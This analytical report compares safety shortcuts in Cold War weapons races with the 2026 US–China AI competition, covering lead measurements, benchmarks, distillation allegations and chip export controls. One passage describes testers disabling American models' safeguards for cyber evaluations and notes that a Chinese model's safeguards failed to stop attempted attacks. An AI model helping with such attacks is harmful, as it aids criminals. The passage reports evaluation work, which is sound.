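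The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The organisers accepted doubtful weather because President Truman was about to meet Stalin and wanted to know whether the weapon worked. The chief weather forecaster had preferred a later date, and a thunderstorm delayed the explosion by only an hour and a half. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate ranches if too much radioactive dust, or fallout, landed on them. Fallout did land on several families, but nobody moved them, and secrecy prevented any warning.

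### The hydrogen bomb and Castle Bravo

The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is closer to that of a leading power that fears losing its lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than many American officials had expected. That October, scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the bomb could kill civilians on an almost unlimited scale, and that America's atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union even if it built hydrogen bombs first.

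Truman overruled opponents of the hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against the programme at the final meeting, which lasted only a few minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he decided that the United States had no choice. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, proposed postponing the first test to see whether the Soviet Union would agree to a ban. Officials rejected the proposal. In these decisions, fear of losing the lead made the United States accept a more dangerous technology and refuse a delay.

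Fear is harder to blame for the accident that followed. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium and assumed that the lithium-7 would do almost nothing. Fast neutrons also split the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so the bomb had far more fuel than the designers had allowed for.

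The London Review of Books' *Britain's thermonuclear bluff* describes the yield as a surprise even to the weapon's designers. The Americans were in a hurry and had begun building a few emergency hydrogen bombs before testing their designs. But inexperience fits the error better than fear does, because the designers do not seem to have suspected the reaction, and more time would have helped only if it had led somebody to measure it.

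They took a more deliberate risk with nearby islanders. The US Navy had moved the people of Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles from Bikini, before much smaller tests in 1946, but in 1954 it left them there. Forecasters reported less favourable winds on the night before the explosion, and the commanders went ahead. Fallout burned the islanders' skin, and the navy took two days to start moving them. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose crew returned to port later that month with radiation sickness, according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear history, and one crew member died that September.

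The explosion then alarmed the British government. Churchill told Parliament in March 1955 that the hydrogen bomb would give world domination to any great power that alone possessed it (International Churchill Society, 1955). The Americans had built the weapon out of fear of the Soviet Union, and it became one of Britain's reasons for hurrying at Windscale.

### The missile gap

In October 1957, in the same week as the Windscale fire, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb to America. For the next four years, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, the weapon that would matter most, but this "missile gap" turned out to favour the United States. The United States was the leading power throughout this period, with far more bombers and nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

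The US Air Force built bases for the Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, while still testing it. It had chosen this approach before Sputnik and pushed it harder afterwards. Crews had to pump liquid oxygen into the later Atlas missiles inside underground silos. In 1963 and 1964, accidents destroyed four silos while crews were practising what they would do in a war. None of the missiles was carrying a nuclear warhead.

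Fear of a surprise missile attack also changed how the air force handled its bombers. By 1960 about a third of them stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, and some flew with hydrogen bombs so that an attack could not destroy them on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of nearly four megatons each. One bomb went through most of the steps to detonation. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

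The air force kept bombers in the air so that they were more likely to survive an attack, knowing that this also made accidents more likely. Because the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, the United States got much less protection in return than it thought. The trade might have been reasonable if Soviet missiles had been as numerous as people feared.

Changes in warhead design both raised and lowered the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Crews kept the nuclear core of earlier bombs apart from the explosives until the plane was in flight. From the late 1950s, new weapons came fully assembled, which made them ready sooner but meant that a fire or crash might set off a nuclear explosion. The laboratories therefore tried to make each weapon "one-point safe", so that an accidental detonation at one point in the explosives would produce almost no nuclear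 yield. During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, President Eisenhower let Los Alamos run small, secret experiments to check whether weapons met this standard.

The warhead for the first Polaris submarine missiles failed the one-point standard, and the navy wanted the missiles at sea by the end of 1960. Engineers put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, which a motor would pull out when the warhead was armed. Years later, inspectors found that the wire could become brittle and break, so a large share of the warheads might not have exploded. The laboratory had unknowingly put safety ahead of reliability during a panic about Soviet missiles.

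### The Soviet Union as challenger

The Soviet Union was usually trying to catch up with the United States, and several of its accidents were worse. To make plutonium quickly after the war, it built the Mayak complex in the Ural Mountains. The complex at first poured highly radioactive waste into a nearby river. In September 1957, a waste tank there exploded after its cooling failed. Davies reports that the authorities evacuated 10,000 people and did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989.

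In 1960 the Soviet Union had very few practical missiles and badly needed a new one, the R-16. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. On 24 October, technicians were repairing faults on the launch pad with the missile fully fuelled. Safe practice required them to drain the fuel first, but that would have delayed the launch by weeks. Nedelin sat near the missile to hurry them along. An electrical signal started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the fuel below it. The fire killed Nedelin and at least 73 others, and some counts put the total above 120. The government falsely announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

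This looks like the laggard's gamble in the formal models, except that the models assume cutting safety saves time. Here, draining the tanks would probably have produced a missile sooner. The explosion killed many of the people who knew the R-16 best, and the missile did not fly until February 1961.

In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for an agreement. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that cheap germ weapons would mostly help weaker countries. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too, and Soviet scientists worried about falling behind in modern biology.

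In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Officials blamed bad meat. A race deadline does not explain the missing filter, but because of secrecy, doctors did not know what they were treating and no independent inspector could visit the laboratory.

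The two countries differed for reasons besides their positions in the race. Soviet managers answered to a government that could punish delay severely, and no free press or elected committee could expose their mistakes. The United States had secret laboratories too, but newspapers reported the Goldsboro crash the next day, although the government hid how close the bomb had come to exploding.

### Safeguards and restraint under rivalry

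In 1958, at the height of the fear about Soviet missiles, Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND warned that an accident or a disturbed officer might set off an American bomb. They recommended locks on the weapons and stricter rules for the people who handled them. Late in 1960, members of Congress visited American bases in Europe and found allied planes loaded with American nuclear bombs, some guarded by a single American soldier.

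Engineers developed permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Military commanders objected that a lock could delay a response or fail in a war. Kennedy went ahead, partly for safety and partly to keep allied governments from using American bombs on their own. The order did not cover long-range bombers or submarines, whose commanders resisted locks for much longer.

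Like the bombers, the locks forced a choice between safety and readiness, and this time Kennedy chose safety. But he ordered the locks when he felt ahead, because American officials had learned in September 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary. The timing suggests that confidence made the locks easier to accept, although fear of accidents had grown and early technical work had begun during the missile gap scare.

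The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space raises a similar question of timing, because it came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. U.S. military chiefs worried that the Soviet Union would gain from the treaty, and Teller urged the Senate to reject it. To win support, Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, keep the weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume the banned tests if the Soviet Union broke the agreement.

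Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, told the Senate that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty would prolong American superiority because limiting Soviet tests would slow Soviet progress. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A worried leader can therefore accept a limit because it expects its lead to shrink faster without one. Agreement was also easier because each country could detect the other's explosions in the air from a distance. The treaty did not ban underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than an underground explosion.

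Eisenhower paused nuclear testing in 1958, when public fear of the missile gap was growing, which makes the pause in some ways the better counterexample. But he had photographs from spy planes and doubted that the gap existed. The pause is therefore evidence that a president can resist a public panic, but weaker evidence of what a president who shared it would do.

### Fear, secrecy, deadlines and inexperience

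The cases have different main causes.

| Case | Position of the state in that technology | Precaution missing or reduced | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale's design | Behind | Proper allowance for stored energy | Inexperience, made worse by American secrecy |
| Windscale, 1952–57 | Behind | A shutdown until staff understood the releases | Fear of losing status, which led to deadlines |
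| Trinity | Ahead | A warning to neighbours, and settled weather | Secrecy and a deadline |
| Castle Bravo's yield | Ahead, with the rival gaining | Measurement of lithium-7 | Inexperience |
| Bombers in the air, 1958–61 | Ahead, but believed it was behind in missiles | Keeping hydrogen bombs on the ground in peacetime | Fear of a surprise attack |
| R-16 missile | Behind | Draining the fuel before repairs | A deadline |
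| Sverdlovsk | Behind in modern biology | A working filter and outside inspection | Carelessness and secrecy |

Only the bomber case clearly fits the claim that a leading power becomes careless with its own technology because it thinks it is losing its lead. In most of the other cases, fear of a rival helped start the programme, but the missing precaution had a more ordinary cause. Fear was still partly to blame, since it often led to the secrecy and the deadlines. But a government that feared a rival could still let engineers move a deadline or ask an outsider to check their work.

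The choice of cases may exaggerate the danger of working under pressure. Historians write books about reactor fires but seldom about precautions such as spare fuel channels. If nine in ten nuclear projects of the period had tight deadlines, about nine in ten accidents would have happened on those projects even if the deadlines did no harm. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to list programmes without knowing which had accidents, then compare their precautions before and after leaders became more worried about falling behind.

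Secrecy biases the record the other way, by hiding failures. The public waited more than 30 years for a Soviet admission about Mayak and for the full report on Windscale. Other failures may still be in closed archives, especially near misses, which are easier to hide than fires. Until engineers' papers on the Goldsboro crash became public, outsiders could not have known whether the switch was one of several working safeguards, which would have been reassuring, or the only one.

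A government that gives up a safety margin in a panic may not restore it when the panic ends. The US air force kept armed bombers in the air during the missile gap, and it expanded the flights after American officials discovered in September 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead. This suggests that fear of falling behind was not the only reason for them. The flights continued after a plane carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966, and ended only after another crashed in Greenland in 1968. By then they were an established routine with powerful defenders.

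## How large the American AI lead is and how it is perceived

During 2026, careful analysts' estimates of the American AI lead ranged from about two months to eight months, so people who wanted to sound alarmed or reassured could always find a figure that suited them. Nobody can count AI capability the way Americans counted missiles in 1961 to end the missile gap scare.

### Models

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares them with the best publicly available closed models. The leading open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on a progress index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its newer Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

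Part of that gap is waiting time, because it was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and grew by a day each day until 3 December. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date, the gap was 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis index that month, Kimi scored 55, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and three other leading American models each scored 53.

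The research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The gap would be six months if catching up required the open model to have a higher estimated score.

The choice of tests matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which its staff chose before seeing any results, it was about eight months behind. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's best model at the time.

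| Test | Subject | Questions held back from developers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | No | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 44% |

The gap between the two models is small on well-known tests and large on tests whose questions developers could not practise on. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking test, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the pattern. Under Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, the choice of test could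 determine whether the United States can spend two months or eight on extra caution.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the real gap may be larger. Chinese companies may also hold models back.

Testing models for longer before release makes a country's decline harder to measure. Suppose an American company finishes a model in June and spends three extra months testing it. The gap between the two countries' public models could shrink by up to three months even though neither country's laboratories have gained ground. A leading power that becomes more careful can therefore appear to be losing its lead, and opponents of testing can then cite the smaller gap as a reason to test less.

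### Hacking ability

The gap seems wider in cybersecurity, which governments watch closely. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index and matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

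*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was far less capable at cyberattacks than the best American models. When the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

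However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most those models could do. The public gets the American models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from the American models, even though it is less capable.

### Computing power and adoption

The American lead in computing power is much larger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. These figures count chips by location, so any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is not counted as China's. The amount of capacity added doubles about every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of the total is less than nine months old, so American rules on chip sales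 could change the balance quickly.

Surveys of AI adoption differ on whether China or the United States is ahead. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three. In July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found almost equal adoption in China (56 per cent) and North America (57 per cent). In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 per cent in the United States, though China would still have 2.6 times as many users.

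China leads in factory robots, with about 2 million in 2024 compared with America's 394,000, but three American companies hold more than half of the world market for cloud computing. Some American adoption of AI also depends on Chinese technology. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

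This alarm seems to have been a response to a cheap model coming from China at least as much as to any change in the size of the lead. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, had been only 71 days behind in July 2024 and caused no comparable panic. On tests compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's previous model had already come within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December. However, *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

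Politicians also used the shock to defend decisions they had already made. On the day R1 came out, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Alarm about R1 had not yet begun, so it can hardly have caused the decision. Transformer quotes David Sacks's later comment that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

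Later in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, security and even cost, but that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models around the world.

In July 2026 the gap again seemed almost closed. Developers in a blind test preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Analysts cited in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. A week after the launch, the British and American testers published their much less flattering results on hacking. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, which is closer than R1 was.

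The worry then moved to China, where people began asking whether their country's models could still compete. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the commentator She Zongming, describes two months in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing new flagship models while Chinese companies released only smaller, faster ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro restored some confidence in October. During the same half-year, observers in each country had feared that the other was pulling ahead or catching up.

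### How much China copied

China has roughly a seventh as much computing power as the United States, yet its best models are only months behind the best American ones. Its engineers may be unusually efficient, or they may be learning from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common, but American companies' terms of use restrict it.

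In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024. It says they used resellers and proxies to get round restrictions on Chinese users, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and a threat to American technological leadership.

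Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 improved because of new designs for the model and its training, as She Zongming reports. He adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences, which he considers a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. This is evidence against complete dependence, but Moonshot could have combined its own inventions with American outputs, including outputs it collected before the defences improved.

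The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American safeguards block many answers about hacking, so a company that relied on copying would have fewer examples to learn from. Moonshot might also have had less computing power to spare for this kind of training, or less interest in it. The evidence for large-scale copying is stronger than the evidence about how many months it saved.

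How much Chinese progress depends on copying affects what a worried leader should do. If it depends mainly on copying, China can follow closely but will struggle to overtake the United States, and each American release helps it advance. The United States would then gain little from rushing out its next model and more from protecting its models. If Chinese companies are advancing mostly through their own work, the American lead is less secure, and speed might preserve more of it. The agencies' account therefore supports cutting safety tests less than its alarming language might suggest.

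### Who promotes the fear

People with opposite aims have used the fear of China. Transformer traces its use by American technology companies to 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

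Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration that year, to support its requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

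OpenAI's lobbyist called the American lead narrow in 2025, and measurements since then mostly support his claim, though he had a motive for making it. The head of the American Edge Project argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Fifty different sets of rules could indeed take up a company's time without making anyone safer, but that supports one good national rule at least as much as it supports having none. A narrow lead justifies dropping safety tests only if the tests use up a large part of it, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that they use up very little.

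Supporters of export controls cite the same danger. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Amodei has said China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. His company would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

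Transformer is connected to the dispute through its main funder, which also supported two research organisations that were close to the Biden administration's policy on chips. But Transformer criticises the race story behind that policy, and its evidence about lobbying is mostly public statements and spending that others can check.

The story that China will certainly catch up spreads partly for reasons other than money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that it reaches more people because it is simple. The longer-term outlook is harder to summarize because it depends on which companies earn enough to pay for the next generation of models.

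The advertisers evidently expect voters to care about China, but their spending cannot show whether the message makes voters less willing to accept safety rules. A survey experiment could test this by showing the message to a random half of the participants, then asking everyone whether they support compulsory testing. An effect on voters could matter even if officials ignored the message.

### How China describes the contest

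Chinese official documents describe a different kind of competition. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, concentrates on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI sounds more like "general-purpose AI" than a machine that surpasses people.

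Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

This is good evidence about China's public priorities, but governments do not publish all their plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies have far less money than American ones, although the gap may be narrowing. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI (2026). Some people in China also follow the contest much as Americans do, as She Zongming's worries about league tables show.

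American statements can make the two countries' views more alike. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### Whose perception counts

American officials disagree about what losing would mean. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, so he could think the country was losing if foreign companies switched to cheap Chinese models, even if American models were better on every test. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close, and an official who doesn't think AGI is close has less reason to fear a gap of a few months. In June 2026 Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, close to CAISI's estimate and two to three times Raschka's December estimate. In September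 Trump said the United States was ahead, while three of his agencies warned of a threat to its leadership.

To learn when the American government became afraid, a historian would therefore have to find out who made a particular decision about safety, which kind of lead that person was watching, and what they believed about it beforehand. The date of a Chinese release or of a fall in the measured gap would not be enough. July 2026 is a possible test case, because Kimi K3 caused alarm and the government's own testers soon had reassuring results about hacking. If officials who had read those results still wanted shorter tests, either they were watching a different measure of the lead or they had wanted shorter tests all along.

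## Export controls as the conduct of a worried leader

American officials have acted on their worry about Chinese AI mainly by deciding which chips China may buy. These decisions are better evidence than speeches because they cost American companies money and risk retaliation.

Motives other than fear could also explain export controls. If officials follow the preventive logic Levy described, they would consistently deny China advanced chips and become stricter as the American lead shrinks. If commercial interest prevails, they would allow the sales that chip companies lobby for. If they mainly want controls as a bargaining tool, they would impose them before negotiations and relax them in return for concessions.

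### Tightening under Biden

For years the United States followed a "sliding scale", trying to keep China a couple of chip generations behind. Jake Sullivan abandoned that approach in September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, and warned of a competitor determined to overtake American technology. He also said that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary and gradually weaken its forces in battle.

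New rules followed three weeks later, on 7 October. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, goods for its supercomputers, or equipment for factories making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, and the government would normally refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives mainly military reasons, such as China's work on nuclear and autonomous weapons. It also mentions human rights abuses and China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. At a public briefing on 13 October, the bureau said the rules reflected Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

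The first rules covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which based the limit mainly on processing power. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

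Chinese companies could still use chips in other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, and most other countries would each get a quota of roughly 50,000 leading chips until 2027. Companies that met the government's conditions could get permission to build data centres abroad. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this restriction applied to the most advanced closed models, beginning with those trained using at least 10^26 computing operations.

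### Selling under Trump

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from companies and allied governments. It promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

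The administration also changed its mind about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later it let sales resume, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

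Trump went further after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that autumn, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power by the US government's measure. The chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had lobbied for months before the decision, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). He argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

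The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Officials would now review each application to sell the H200 and similar chips individually, instead of normally refusing them all. The seller had to certify that American customers would not have to wait longer for their own chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent laboratory had to test samples of each shipment, and the buyer had to keep banned users from renting the chips remotely.

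The bureau said the rule was meant to preserve American technological superiority and leadership in AI. Sullivan had given much the same reason for refusing such sales, so official reasons are almost useless for telling the motives apart.

Many Republicans in Congress disliked the new policy. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that American chips could greatly strengthen China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports the administration's reply that the chips on sale were generations behind the latest ones. A week after the hearing, a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review such sales and ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips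 to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)). By November, negotiators were discussing the measure as part of the annual defence bill.

That month Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, which covered December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four are on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly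 support the Chinese military.

Far fewer chips may have reached China than the United States approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, compared with approvals for almost 580,000 Nvidia chips. In November the company said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It did not explain why, but Beijing had been restricting imports.

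### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the administration issued a rule on the overseas data centres that the diffusion rule had been meant to cover. Its official purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop Chinese companies from getting round the ban on buying chips by renting them in third countries. The rule itself, quoted by Johnson in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), states more directly that it will make training advanced models harder for these companies.

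The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a limit equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can keep using the chips for their ordinary services.

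Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. At the same time, the administration finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

Fear of China does not obviously explain the rule's timing. Huang had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. But officials had been working on the idea for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing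 Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* calls the rule long awaited and suggests it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal may therefore have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

It also exposed a quarrel inside the administration. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that Lutnick's Commerce Department had not. Commerce then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, although it came out under Commerce's name. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to protect a fragile relationship with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department replied jointly that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

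Trump refused to take sides. "One wants to be friendly with China and one wants to have a blowup," he said, and called both views acceptable.

### Which motive fits the record

| Episode | What officials did | Motive that fits best | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2025 | Tightened controls repeatedly | Prevention | The American lead was not yet visibly shrinking |
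| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Commerce | They kept the ban on direct sales of the best chips |
| April to July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales, then allowed them | Bargaining | They later took a share of the revenue |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Approved 879,000 chips | Commerce, with some bargaining | They refused about three quarters of the chips requested, or left them undecided |
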